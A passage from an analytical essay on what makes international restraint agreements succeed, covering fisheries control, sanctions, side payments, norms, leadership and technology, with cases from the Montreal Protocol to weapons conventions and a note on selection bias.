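In 2000, for example, the US government declared the west coast fishery for bottom-dwelling fish a disaster. It closed large areas to fishing and, in 2003, bought out 91 trawlers, mostly with a loan that the remaining owners had to repay. Since 2011, owners have held individual shares of the total catch, and every trawler in the programme has carried an observer or a camera. Several stocks recovered, including canary rockfish in 2015.

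The government could do this because countries gained control of fishing within 200 miles of their coasts, mostly in the 1970s. It can exclude a newcomer, impose a fine or require a camera without negotiating with other states. Downs and colleagues describe these zones as a dramatic improvement for the same reason. The relevant measure of concentration may therefore be the number of authorities that control access, even if thousands of boats fish under them. If the score counted authorities, such a fishery would have a single producer.

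Control by one government isn't enough, however. Most of the northern cod lived inside Canada's 200-mile zone when the stock collapsed. Scientists had overestimated how many fish there were, and ministers, worried about jobs, set quotas too high. A government also needs accurate information and has to be willing to impose the losses from restraint on its own voters.

### Sanctions, payments, norms and leaders

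Each success in the table has other explanations. Penalties fit the pattern almost as well as observability. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders, the fur seal treaty closed markets to illegal skins, and ports could detain tankers. The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable threat, and penalties on the high seas have usually been weak. Leaded petrol is the main exception, since no worldwide sanction forced countries to give it up. A government can't punish a breach it doesn't know about, so detection and punishment usually occur together, and eight cases are too few to separate their effects.

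Payments helped limit CFCs and the hunting of fur seals, and foreign money helped Russia destroy its chemical weapons. But tanker owners paid for their own equipment. Payment seems most important when a party that could ruin the agreement would lose by joining, and it is possible only if someone else gains enough from the agreement to pay.

The moral norm against poison is much older than any modern treaty and probably helps explain why most armies avoid chemical weapons. It did little to stop the Soviet biological programme, perhaps because people are less likely to follow a norm when they don't expect to be caught. Norms also can't explain why ships have separate tanks, since few people outside the industry had heard of them.

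A powerful country can push an agreement forward by acting first or threatening to act alone. The United States did both on CFCs, and its threat to set its own tanker rules in the 1970s made other governments act faster. But other countries still need a reason to comply after signing. The United States also led on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union cheated. Leadership also helps only if the leader wants restraint, and the United States slowed the phaseout of methyl bromide by obtaining most of the exemptions.

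Technology can change the parties' interests without any of these. In Downs's example, governments around the North Sea banned oil companies from using oil-based drilling fluids after water-based ones became available.

### When the agreement creates the conditions

Successful restraint can also produce the three conditions. The Montreal Protocol encouraged research on CFC substitutes, and the end of most legal production made violations easier to detect. A treaty created the chemical weapons inspectors. Bans on leaded petrol concentrated production of the additive by driving most of its producers out of business.

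Scoring conditions at the time of signing, as the table mostly does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Firms may develop a substitute, and governments may build instruments, because they expect an agreement. DuPont was already planning for limits on CFCs in 1986. A better test compares the restricted product with similar products that no treaty threatened, as Dugoua's study of patents does, but few other cases have enough data.

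Selection can bias the comparison in the opposite direction, making favourable conditions look less important than they are. Suppose there are 50 easy problems, for which the conditions are met, and 50 hard ones. Governments write treaties for 40 of the easy problems, and 32 of the treaties succeed. They write treaties for only ten of the hard problems, those they are unusually determined to solve, and seven succeed. Governments have then solved 64% of the easy problems and 14% of the hard ones, but someone who studied only the treaties would find success rates of 80% and 70% and might conclude that the conditions hardly matter. A fair test would therefore have to include agreements that governments considered but never made, which are much harder to count.
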